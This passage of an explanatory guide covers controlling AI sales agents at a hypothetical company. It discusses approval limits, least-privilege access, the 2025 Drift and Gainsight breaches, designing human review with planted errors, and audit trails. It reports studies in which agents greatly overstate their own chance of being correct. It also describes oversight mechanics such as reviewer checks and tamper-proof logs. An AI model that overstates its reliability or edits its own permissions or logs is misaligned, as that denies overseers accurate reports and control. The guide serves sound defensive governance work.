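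This limit will sometimes stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. If 40 deals change stage each week, and each change is equally likely to add or subtract $25,000, the net movement will reach the limit by chance in nearly one week in four. Somebody then has to review that week's changes, but the limit seems worth the extra work.

### Why stated confidence is a poor gate

A company could instead let the agent act without approval whenever it estimates that it is at least 80% likely to be right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 programming tasks. After each attempt, a second agent running the same model inspected the work and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded 35% of the time, but its average estimate was 73%. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time with an average estimate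 of 77%, and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 27% of the time with an average estimate of 61%.

Recalibration, which adjusts the estimates to match past results, removed almost all of GPT-5.2 Codex's overconfidence. But it can't improve how well the estimates separate good work from bad. Given one successful attempt and one failure, the model had rated the success higher only 58% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. The corrected estimates would therefore mostly be close to 35%, and an 80% threshold would send nearly every task to a person.

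Telling the second agent to look for faults cut the share of failed attempts given an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45% across the three models. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found GPT-5.1 overconfident on five other sets of tasks with all three estimation methods tested. Both studies used older models on tasks that the models usually failed, so the gap may be a different size in routine CRM work.

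*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce's research group, estimates an agent's confidence by training a simple model on features of its whole run, and reports better results than existing methods on eight benchmarks. COSO accepts using confidence to decide whether an agent may act without approval, but only under strict conditions. In its example, an agent that matches accounting entries posts them only if its confidence is above a threshold the company has validated and no policy exception applies. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff check a sample of the results afterward.

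Brackwell could validate a threshold for closing dates by having someone check the changes that scored above it. If 300 in a row are correct, the error rate is probably below 1%. Until then, it is better to base gates on facts the software can check, such as the size of a discount or the number of records.

### Identity, access and separate duties

An agent could get around these limits by using somebody else's access, so Brackwell gives each agent its own identity and makes a named employee responsible for it. If an agent worked under a seller's login, the CRM would record its changes as the seller's, and Brackwell couldn't block the agent without blocking the seller.

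Each agent gets the least access its work requires. The lead-scoring agent can read leads and write one field, the score. The forecasting agent can read every deal but cannot change any. The agent that answers customers can see only the account it is dealing with. IMDA says that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a seller who may not see a colleague's prices should not be able to get them by asking the agent. IMDA also reports that the drug company MSD by default confines agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own system.

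*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to payments, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An intruder who gains control of one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have taken these actions.

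The minimum access an agent needs is harder to define than the minimum for older software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, asks how to define it when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In the meantime, Brackwell can grant the agent the access it used in its 300 test tasks, and add more on request with an expiry date.

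COSO also recommends separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its output. At Brackwell, a sales operations manager writes the agent's instructions and a finance analyst approves exceptions. If one person did both jobs, a manager who was below quota could loosen the discount rule and then approve the results. Changing a limit takes two people, including one who doesn't work in sales. The agent can't change its own permissions or edit its logs.

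The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that other agents could approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person could also review them when the stakes are high. Approval by another agent is a doubtful safeguard if the agents share a model, as the two in Anthropic's office shop did. An agent can check a discount against a written rule, but ordinary software can do that more reliably.

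### The 2025 breaches

Two incidents in 2025 showed what a sales tool's access can expose. In one, intruders misused the access that Drift, an AI chat agent made by Salesloft, had to its customers' Salesforce records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from about August 8 to August 18 they searched customer accounts, support cases, user records and opportunities. Salesforce's core platform was not at fault. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that more than 700 organisations were affected. One of them, Palo Alto Networks, described its loss as mostly business contacts, internal sales account data and basic support data in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025).

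The intruders targeted two security companies, Okta and Zscaler, with opposite results, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. Okta had set its systems to accept Drift's access only from approved network locations, which blocked the attempts. Zscaler had no such limit and lost customers' contact details, commercial information and the text of some support cases. It had stopped using Drift in July but had left the access active, planning to retire it by the end of August. Okta sells identity products and so has an interest in promoting such limits, but Zscaler's security chief drew the same lesson from his own company's loss. Okta's security chief said that setting up the limit can take days or weeks of testing.

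In the autumn, intruders misused the access of Gainsight, which makes software for managing existing customers. Okta mentions more than 200 organisations, while Gainsight's *Supporting our customers and community* says it knew of "only a handful" whose data was affected. Both may be right, because intruders can have access to a company's records without taking any. TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025) reports that Salesforce withdrew the apps' access.

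Salesforce had already tightened one default so that, from September, most users could no longer connect apps their company had not installed (*Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions*, 2025). This helps protect companies from unknown apps, but probably not from a breach at a supplier whose app they chose to install.

Approval gates would not have helped in either case, because someone who steals an agent's access can use it without going through the agent. Restricting where the access works, or revoking it the day a company stops using the tool, would have prevented much of the damage. Limiting each agent to the access it needs would have reduced what remained exposed. An agent that books Brackwell's demonstrations needs names and a calendar, not the value of all 200 deals.

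### How much autonomy to allow

Forrester recommends what it calls "agentish" systems, which act only within set workflows and approval thresholds, over fully agentic systems, which would set their own goals and change their own strategy. One reason is the spread of errors. Another is that revenue leaders answer to finance chiefs, boards and regulators, so they must be able to explain and reverse what a system did. Forrester also argues that managers go back to spreadsheets once sellers stop trusting a system.

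The first reason is convincing for discounts and contracts, which Brackwell can't take back. Forrester also suggests that uncontrolled autonomy could make forecasts less accurate, but restricting what an agent may do doesn't fix this. A model that overstates every win probability by five points adds $1.0 million to Brackwell's forecast even if it isn't allowed to change any records. Forrester counts follow-ups among the "low-judgment" tasks that suit autonomy, but the bottling plant's two-line message showed that a follow-up can require judgment.

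People who want agents to have wider autonomy argue that approvals are slow and costly. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, and warns that constant requests lead to alert fatigue. If an agent makes 200 updates a week and each takes three minutes to approve, approvals take ten hours a week. If updates grew by 31% a month, the rate in Salesforce's usage data, approvals would take about 250 hours a week after a year, which is the work of more than six full-time employees.

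Queues also grow faster than the workload. When requests arrive at random and one person handles them, the standard formula is

average hours from request to decision = 1 ÷ (requests the approver can handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

If an approver can handle 20 requests an hour, requests wait an average of 12 minutes for an answer when 15 arrive each hour, but an hour when 19 arrive. Approvers therefore need spare time, which a company may be tempted to cut.

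The cost argument is strongest for small decisions. In Tannenbaum's website trial, the agent did about as well as human staff and saved more than $3 a conversation. That saving adds up over thousands of short chats but hardly matters for a $100,000 deal, where ten minutes of a manager's time might prevent a $10,000 mistake.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter than Forrester and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most of Brackwell's table, because a CRM contains personal details and confidential prices. The agencies wrote mainly for governments and critical infrastructure, and a software seller can reasonably accept more risk, but its management should make that choice deliberately and put it in writing.

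The same guidance recommends increasing an agent's independence in steps, which both sides of the dispute could accept. Brackwell could start each type of decision one level stricter than the table and relax it after 300 consecutive approvals without a correction. At 40 stage changes a week, that takes about eight weeks. New-deal discounts might come up only five times a week, so they would need more than a year, and a new model from the vendor would restart the count. Some types of decision may therefore never get enough approvals to be relaxed. Even 300 approvals are weak evidence if the approvers weren't really checking.

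## Making human review catch errors

Suppose a manager at Brackwell approves 300 of the agent's proposed discounts in a row without correcting any. If one proposal in 20 were a mistake and the manager caught 80% of mistakes, a run that long would be almost impossible. Either the agent makes far fewer mistakes than that or the manager has stopped reading the proposals, and the approval log looks the same in both cases. Reviewers can also reject good work. Brackwell has to measure both kinds of error, because a warning that makes people more suspicious of bad output tends to make them more suspicious of good output too.

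### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output after seeing the machine make mistakes, even when the alternative is worse.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015, after five experiments. Participants predicted how well business students would do from their applications, or ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately than people did. Participants saw the results of the model's forecasts, a person's, both or neither, then chose whether to tie a cash bonus to the model's forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when it had just outperformed the person. In the first experiment, about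 two-thirds of those who hadn't seen the model's results chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had.

Aversion to algorithms may grow with the stakes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which 71% of participants chose an algorithm for less serious decisions and 51% for more serious ones. Brackwell's managers may therefore override the agent most often on its largest deals. Overriding it can be right, since the consulting firm's staff in Rezazadeh's study predicted slightly better than the models when deals were weighted by value.

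The evidence for automation bias is just as strong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that when people received misleading AI advice, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% among non-experts in an art task and from 51% to 44% among professionals in a dermatology task. In the art task, the people who best resisted bad advice also tended to do worse when the advice was right, so many of them were probably suspicious of all advice rather than good at spotting bad advice.

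*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment where the AI was right 75% of the time. Overrides were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. Random overrides would have added three errors for each one corrected, so people did only a little better than chance. Changing how the AI presented its advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals in which reviewers often edited a strong model's work back toward average.

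A company can't assume it knows whether its reviewers rely on AI too much or too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review in which people relied on AI too little more often than too much, although this depended heavily on the setting. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this research uses artificial checking tasks. A volunteer judging pictures for an hour has less knowledge and less to lose than a sales manager. Brackwell therefore needs figures for its own reviewers.

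### Letting people adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a remedy for algorithm aversion in a second paper, published in 2018. Participants predicted high school students' percentile scores on a maths test, and learned that the model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and to 73% when they could change ten of the 20 forecasts. Being able to adjust the forecasts also made participants more accurate, because they stayed close to a model that predicted better than they did. In another experiment, about as many people chose the model when they could move its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could move them by up to ten, so people seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much.

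Companies have long let forecasters change a model's forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies, where planners adjusted statistical forecasts of demand for each product. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which also went in the wrong direction more often. Planners probably made large changes when they knew something specific, such as a lost customer, and small ones because they felt they ought to do something. The poorer results of upward adjustments suggest that planners were too optimistic.

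These two findings conflict, because the small adjustments that persuade people to use a model are the ones that tend to make it less accurate. For Brackwell, the harm depends on whether the adjustments cancel out. If sellers move each of the 200 win probabilities up or down by two percentage points at random, the typical effect on the forecast is √200 × $100,000 × 0.02, or about $28,000, which is a small error to accept for getting 20 people to use the system. If they raise every probability by two points, the forecast rises by $400,000. Brackwell could let sellers make small changes freely but apply the agent's limit to them too, so that somebody outside sales looks at the changes once they have moved the forecast by a net $250,000.

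Some companies will instead ask an agent to combine the sellers' estimates with a model's. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, tested whether such an agent treats the two alike. They gave GPT-4 pairs of predictions, labelled some as human and others as machine-made, and calculated how close its final answer came to each:

weight on the person = |machine − final| ÷ (|person − final| + |machine − final|)

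If a seller gives a deal a 40% chance of closing, the model gives it 20% and the agent settles on 25%, the seller's weight is 5 ÷ (15 + 5), or 25%. In the first test, a prediction labelled as human received about 1.5 points less weight than one with no label, while the machine label made no clear difference. The paper also says that GPT-4 penalised human errors more than machine errors, but its estimates of the two penalties are almost equal.

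An effect of this size hardly matters. If the sellers and the model differed by five percentage points on every deal, the effect would move Brackwell's forecast by about $15,000. GPT-4 is also an old model. The more useful finding is that GPT-4's stated trust in each source didn't match the weight it gave that source. Brackwell should calculate the weights from the numbers, or combine the estimates with a fixed formula instead of using the agent.

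### When a person takes over from an agent

It is easier for a reviewer to correct a number than to rescue a conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on rescuing conversations, which Alibaba ran in August 2024 on its shopping site, Taobao, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. One group of workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, and answered the harder ones themselves. The other group answered all requests themselves. Monitoring software called in the supervisor when a request was beyond the agent or a customer became frustrated, and supervisors could also step in unprompted. The table compares 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people handled alone.

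| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back with the same problem | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software called in a person for a technical problem | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software called in a person because the customer was frustrated | 9% | 41% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
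| Nobody stepped in | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Supervisors could repair technical failures, though this took some time, but they did badly with customers who were already frustrated. In those chats, they answered more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the supervisors had decided the chat could not be rescued. When supervisors stepped in on their own judgment, they usually did so earlier and put in more effort.

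The ratings are weaker evidence for this account than they look, because they fell almost as much when nobody stepped in. Many customers may have disliked dealing with the agent. The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that late rescues failed. Even so, Alibaba randomly assigned workers to groups but did not randomly assign chats to types of rescue, so customers who lost their temper with an agent may have been harder to satisfy from the start.

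Brackwell's sellers have days to step in, not minutes, so they should find it easier to rescue a conversation early. Each seller could see the agent's open conversations and take one over without giving a reason. The software could also alert the seller the first time a buyer repeats a question, instead of waiting for a complaint.

### Why a better agent can produce worse results

People check less when they think a system is good. Qi and Wang built a mathematical model of what follows. A worker spends a fixed time setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends a time t checking and correcting the result. The project succeeds with probability

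1 − e^(−a − t)

where a measures the AI's ability and e is about 2.718. The worker wants as many successful projects as possible in the available hours, so the more able the AI seems, the less time the worker spends on each check.

Suppose that setting up a project takes an hour, that 15 minutes of checking corrects 63% of the AI's failures, and that a worker believes *a* is twice its real value.

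| AI's real success rate | Rate the worker believes | Human work per project after setup | Successful projects in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 29 minutes | 58 |
| 39% | 63% | 11 minutes | 60 |
| 55% | 80% | None | 55 |
| 55% | 55% | 15 minutes | 67 |

The upgrade from 39% to 55% lowers the worker's output from 60 projects to 55, which is less than the worker could achieve without any AI. A worker who knew the true rate would complete 67. In this model, workers who underrate an AI still gain from an upgrade, but less than they could, so overrating is the more dangerous error. Qi and Wang recommend showing workers how often the system actually fails. In *When Better AI Hurts* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues study a related problem involving verification and the handoff from AI to people in service systems.

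Qi and Wang derived their result from equations without observing workers, and in their model a failed project wastes only the time spent on it. A wrong discount costs Brackwell $10,000, so its managers should check more than the model implies. But experiments have found the same change in behavior. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters judged job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those whose AI was right 75% of the time stayed alert and improved with practice.

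Motivating reviewers also becomes more expensive as errors become rarer, according to research by Bastani and Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose a careful check takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer and finds 70% of errors. To cover that effort, Brackwell would have to pay a bonus of about $36 per error caught when 4% of changes are wrong, and about $357 when 0.4% are. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a company might rationally choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. It would be cheaper for Brackwell to add errors of its own for reviewers to find.

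### What 100 reviews can catch

Suppose Brackwell extends the agent's work until it makes 1,000 changes a day, of which 40 are wrong. Its reviewers have time to check 100, or about five hours' work at three minutes each, and they spot 70% of the errors they see. The number they catch is

errors caught = all errors × share of errors among the reviewed changes × share that reviewers spot

If Brackwell picks the 100 changes at random, they contain a tenth of the errors, and reviewers catch 40 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 2.8, or about three. If it picks the riskiest changes and these contain 60% of the errors, reviewers catch 40 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 16.8, or about 17. Better selection helps far more here than more accurate reviewing, because reviewers who spotted every error in a random sample would still catch only four.

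Reviewers also reject some good changes. If they wrongly reject 10% of them, the two methods compare as follows:

| How Brackwell picks the 100 | Wrong changes seen | Errors caught | Good changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| By risk | 24 | 16.8 | 7.6 |

With random selection, the reviewers reject more than three good changes for every error they catch. This can still be worthwhile if a missed error costs $10,000 and a needless rejection wastes a few minutes, but for phone numbers and job titles it would make the records worse.

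Brackwell can use simple rules to find risky changes, such as those that involve the most money, those that depended on interpreting a customer's message, and those where the agent and the seller disagree. A second AI model could flag others. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they found 93. So a second or third checker can be useful even though models share many mistakes. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would take up human reviewers' limited time.

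All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. Omissions are an even bigger problem for Brackwell, because a list of the agent's changes can't include one the agent should have made but didn't. In Salesforce's benchmark, too, when the reply was acceptable, the most common fault was skipping a required step. In some reviews, the reviewer should therefore start from a deal and its recent emails and work out what the record ought to contain.

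Brackwell should still pick perhaps 20 of the 100 changes at random. Otherwise it learns nothing about errors that its selection rules miss. Reviewers would catch at most about three fewer errors a day, and over a month of 20 working days they would check 400 randomly chosen changes.

Growth in the number of changes can outweigh any of these improvements. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while its error rate halves, so that harmful approvals rise by half. If Brackwell's agent went from 1,000 changes a day with 4% wrong to 3,000 with 2% wrong, daily errors would rise from 40 to 60, and 100 reviews would cover a thirtieth of the changes instead of a tenth. Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Brackwell should first decide how much review it can afford, then give the agent more work only if it can accept the harm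 from the errors likely to go uncaught.

### A review procedure

For the forecast and for large deals, reviewers should write down their own estimate before they see the agent's, because seeing the agent's first can lead them to adopt its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. When people saw the model's top two answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right but no better on those it had got wrong, where they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. People who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. In a related result reported by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, advice made people more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

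An independent estimate takes time and isn't needed for something like a job title. At Brackwell, the reviewer could read the bottling plant's emails and enter an estimate of 15% before seeing the agent's 25%. The review is finished if the two estimates are close. If they are far apart, the reviewer looks for a fact that either the reviewer or the agent missed.

The screen should then show the evidence behind the agent's decision. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this with court cases in which a defendant hadn't responded and a reviewer had to check that the claim met each legal requirement. An assistant that cited the relevant passages raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by more than a quarter. For the bottling plant, the screen would show the old and new closing dates, the rule the agent applied, and the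 purchasing office's two-line message in full. The reviewer can judge in seconds whether that message is a real reply, which they couldn't do from a summary such as "customer responded".

Brackwell measures reviewers' attention by hiding five invented errors among each day's 100 reviews. If a reviewer approves one, the software withdraws it before it reaches the CRM and shows the reviewer what was wrong. A month's 100 planted errors are enough to measure a true detection rate of 70% to within about nine percentage points. They take the place of five real reviews a day, which means missing about one real error. Paying reviewers for catching planted errors also works when real mistakes are rare, because Brackwell controls how many it plants.

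The planted errors should vary in difficulty and include omissions, such as a closing date that the agent left unchanged despite an email asking for a delay. They should also resemble the agent's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise the fakes. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a fuller version of this test, in which people are given strong, mediocre and poor AI output. It also reports that experts often struggle to recognise AI mistakes and recover from them. A reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect detection rate, so a second person should recheck a sample of rejected changes and count those that should have been approved.

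A reviewer who overrides the agent records the reason in a sentence. The most useful reasons name a fact that the agent didn't have, such as a phone call in which the plant's finance director asked for a contract. "Feels too low" is also allowed, and Brackwell can later compare overrides based on facts with those based on feelings. Reviewers stay more alert when they expect somebody to ask what they reviewed and why they approved it, according to SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, so they should also have to give a reason for a few approvals each week.

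Finally, Brackwell scores the overrides against what happened. For a win probability it can use the Brier score:

gain from an override = (agent's probability − outcome)² − (person's probability − outcome)²

If a manager raises a deal from 25% to 50%, the gain is 0.3125 when Brackwell wins the deal and −0.1875 when it loses. The override helps on average only if the true chance of winning is above 37.5%, halfway between 25% and 50%. So if managers raise 40 deals this way, Brackwell must win more than 15 of them for the overrides to have improved the forecast.

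This works less well for actions, because a blocked discount, like a dropped lead, leaves no record of what would have happened otherwise. Qi and Wang describe research by De Véricourt and Gurkan on this gap, which they call verification bias. It can leave a decision-maker permanently unsure whether the machine is better. Where a mistake would do little harm, Brackwell could settle some disagreements between reviewer and agent by a coin toss and compare the results.

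With these measurements, Brackwell can set a standard for the review. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that requirements for human oversight should specify detection and intervention rates, because requiring only that a person be present creates an appearance of control. Brackwell might require reviewers to catch 70% of planted errors and reject no more than 10% of good changes. If reviewers fall short, Brackwell should first shorten their queue or improve the evidence on the screen, and treat the agent's changes as unreviewed until they meet the standard.

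### Reviewers whose pay depends on the forecast

The people who know most about a deal usually have something to gain from its forecast, and an override gives them another way to change it. For example, if the head of sales has promised $5.0 million and the agent cuts the forecast to $4.6 million in week ten, overriding the change is easier than discounting to make up the difference or explaining the shortfall to the chief executive.

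Suppose the head of sales overrides the agent's estimates on 20 deals in a quarter, raising 18 from a 25% chance of winning to 50% and lowering the other two to zero. The forecast rises by $400,000. The overrides may be justified, because the agent may be too pessimistic or the head of sales may have heard good news. Brackwell should win about nine of the 18 deals if the overrides are right, and four or five if the agent is right. One quarter has too few deals to distinguish these reliably. Over four such quarters, with 72 raised deals, Brackwell should win about 36 if the overrides are right and 18 if the agent is, a difference that chance is unlikely to hide. Brackwell should score upward and downward overrides separately, since the planners studied by Fildes and colleagues were much better at one than the other.

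An accuracy bonus probably wouldn't solve the problem. If a seller earns $5,000 in commission on a $100,000 deal, a $200 reward for good forecasts won't outweigh the wish to keep a manager's support for the deal. It is better to have sellers supply facts and their own estimates, and have a finance analyst who doesn't report to the head of sales decide whether an override enters the forecast used for the budget. The analyst may be too cautious, because over-forecasts hurt finance more than under-forecasts do, so Brackwell should score the analyst's overrides in the same way.

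The company should also avoid paying reviewers by the number of items they clear. Alibaba paid its workers by volume for chats its agent could handle, without the quality bonus they could earn on other chats. This gave the workers supervising the agent little reason to spend ten minutes on an angry customer. Pay alone doesn't explain the agent's lower ratings, though, because the same pay applied to the chats used for comparison.

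### Keeping the skill to disagree

Review depends on people who can tell when the agent is wrong, a skill they learned by making forecasts and handling customers themselves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that this skill fades as the system takes over the work that maintained it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that more AI assistance can lower productivity when its effect on skill is included.

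People hand over much of the work to AI when they can. In an experiment reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026), 2,234 participants made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with an agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more work. Their text was also better, so delegating it was sensible, but they got less practice at editing. The experiment didn't test whether they became worse editors, and evidence of lost skill among salespeople is still limited.

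Pilots keep up their skills by regularly flying by hand, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends scheduling similar unassisted practice. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* also suggests taking the AI away occasionally. At Brackwell, each of the 20 sellers could estimate ten deals a month with the agent's scores hidden. At three minutes a deal, this would take the team ten hours a month in total. The company needs these independent estimates anyway to check the model for shared errors.

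Reviewers should also keep some customers of their own. Wang and colleagues warn that full-time supervisors may lose touch with customers' problems and be worn out by angry customers. Alibaba's supervisors also handled some chats themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher than those of workers without an agent, probably because the supervisors had more attention to spare. New sellers need more than occasional practice because they have no earlier skill to maintain. Brackwell could have them forecast their own deals for two quarters before they see the agent's scores, and let them review its work only once they can find the planted errors.

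## Keeping records that explain each decision

A reviewer usually checks the agent's work within days, but an auditor may arrive a year later, when the seller has left and the vendor has replaced the model. Suppose an auditor asks why Brackwell's forecast fell from $5.0 million to $4.6 million one Tuesday. The head of sales remembers only that sales went badly that week. The agent can produce a fluent explanation, but that would be new text written a year after the event. To answer properly, Brackwell needs an audit trail, a stored record that lets an outsider reconstruct a decision.

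### Why the forecast fell on Tuesday

Brackwell's log for that day, with similar entries grouped together, might look like this:

| Time | Who acted | Change | Recorded reason | Effect on forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12 | Agent | Moved the bottling plant's closing date into the new budget year | Manager's email of 08:57 | −$25,000 |
| 09:15–11:30 | Agent | Moved five other deals out of the quarter | Five buyers' emails | −$125,000 |
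| 14:05 | Sales operations manager, with a second approver | Replaced version 14 of the agent's instructions: a purchasing office's acknowledgement no longer counts as a reply | Change request | None yet |
| 14:20 | Agent | Lowered 20 deals from 25% to 20%, then stopped at the $250,000 limit | Version 15 | −$100,000 |
| 15:10 | Finance analyst, then agent | Approved the rest; lowered 40 more deals from 25% to 20% | Version 15 | −$200,000 |
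| 16:40 | Head of sales, with the analyst's agreement | Raised two deals from 25% to 50% | Phone calls with both buyers | +$50,000 |

Changed deal facts lowered the forecast by $150,000, the new instruction lowered it by another $300,000, and human overrides raised it by $50,000. Most of the fall therefore came from Brackwell's decision to read old emails differently. That decision may be right, but a board that saw only the total might conclude that customers were losing interest.

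The split depends partly on the order of events. If the instruction had changed first and had also applied to the six postponed deals, it would have removed 66 × $5,000 = $330,000. Postponing those six deals, by then at 20%, would have removed $120,000. The total is the same, but $30,000 moves from the postponements to the instruction. Brackwell can follow the order in the log or average the two results, which gives $315,000 for the instruction and $135,000 for the postponements, as long as it uses the same method every time.

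If the log had left out the version numbers, the 60 lowered probabilities would have looked like 60 pieces of bad news. Software can't reliably work out the cause afterwards. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on failed runs by teams of agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%.

### What to store

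COSO asks companies to keep enough information to understand and validate what an AI system produced. Its list matches most of what Brackwell needs:

| What Brackwell stores | In the bottling plant's record | Matching item in COSO's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Data as they stood | The deal's value, stage, closing date and probability at 09:12 | Inputs |
| Model version and settings | The vendor's exact version name and the settings Brackwell sent | Model version and parameters |
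| Instructions | The full text of version 14 | Prompts and system messages, with their version history |
| Sources retrieved | The manager's email and two earlier ones the agent read | Source references |
| Tool calls and results | The request to change the date and the CRM's confirmation | Plugins used |
| Output | The new date, the reply to the manager and the written reason | Outputs and any confidence scores |
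| Approval | None needed under the rule in force that day | Who approved a change, and when |
| Override and reason | None | Reasons for overrides, attached to the record |

COSO's list includes plugins but not the results they return. Brackwell should record those results too, because the CRM may reject a change that the agent then reports as done. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the log also has to show when the agent wrote each note and which later decisions used that note.

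COSO wants the detail to be proportionate, aiming for "traceability, not paperwork", so a corrected job title needs a less detailed record than a discount. Even full records of 1,000 changes a day, at 50 kilobytes each, take only about 13 gigabytes a year. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises managers to agree early with their auditors what evidence will be sufficient, which is much cheaper than discovering at the end of the year that the records fall short.

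A large log can still lack the information needed to explain a decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of AI systems on invented financial tasks. When the test software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's output, it filled in a default, and the log didn't distinguish defaults from real decisions. When the decision varied between runs, the software also rewrote the logs and left the tool results empty, so a reader couldn't check whether the evidence supported the decision. Brackwell should therefore record every attempt as it happens, including failures and retries, and never edit the log afterwards.

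Ren and colleagues checked whether studies of AI trading agents recorded five elements: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link from each order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. Trading firms may keep better records than researchers do, but a company that buys an agent shouldn't assume that a full audit trail comes with it.

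### Tracing, repeating, explaining and justifying

Tracing a decision means finding out what information the agent had, what it did and who allowed it. Repeating the decision means running the agent again on the same inputs and getting the same result. Explaining it means identifying which inputs led to the result. Justifying it means showing that it was right under the company's rules, given the information available at the time.

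A company can have one of these without the others. In Khatchadourian's records, a model called Granite 3.3 gave the same answer in all eight runs of each of 50 transaction alerts, but it never looked anything up, so its answers were repeatable but had no justification. The manager's email justifies moving the bottling plant's closing date, even if the agent might act differently on another run and nobody can explain what happened inside the model. An auditor mostly needs to trace and justify past decisions. Repetition and explanation are more useful for judging how the agent will handle the next deal.

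### Why a rerun can give a different answer

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(z ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(z ÷ T) over all tokens)

The software then usually draws a token at random. A setting called the temperature (T) controls how often it picks less likely tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a support agent with four possible actions. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the customer's order 64% of the time, passes the case to a person 20%, asks a question 14% and refuses the request 2%. At 0.5, it looks up the order 87% of the time.

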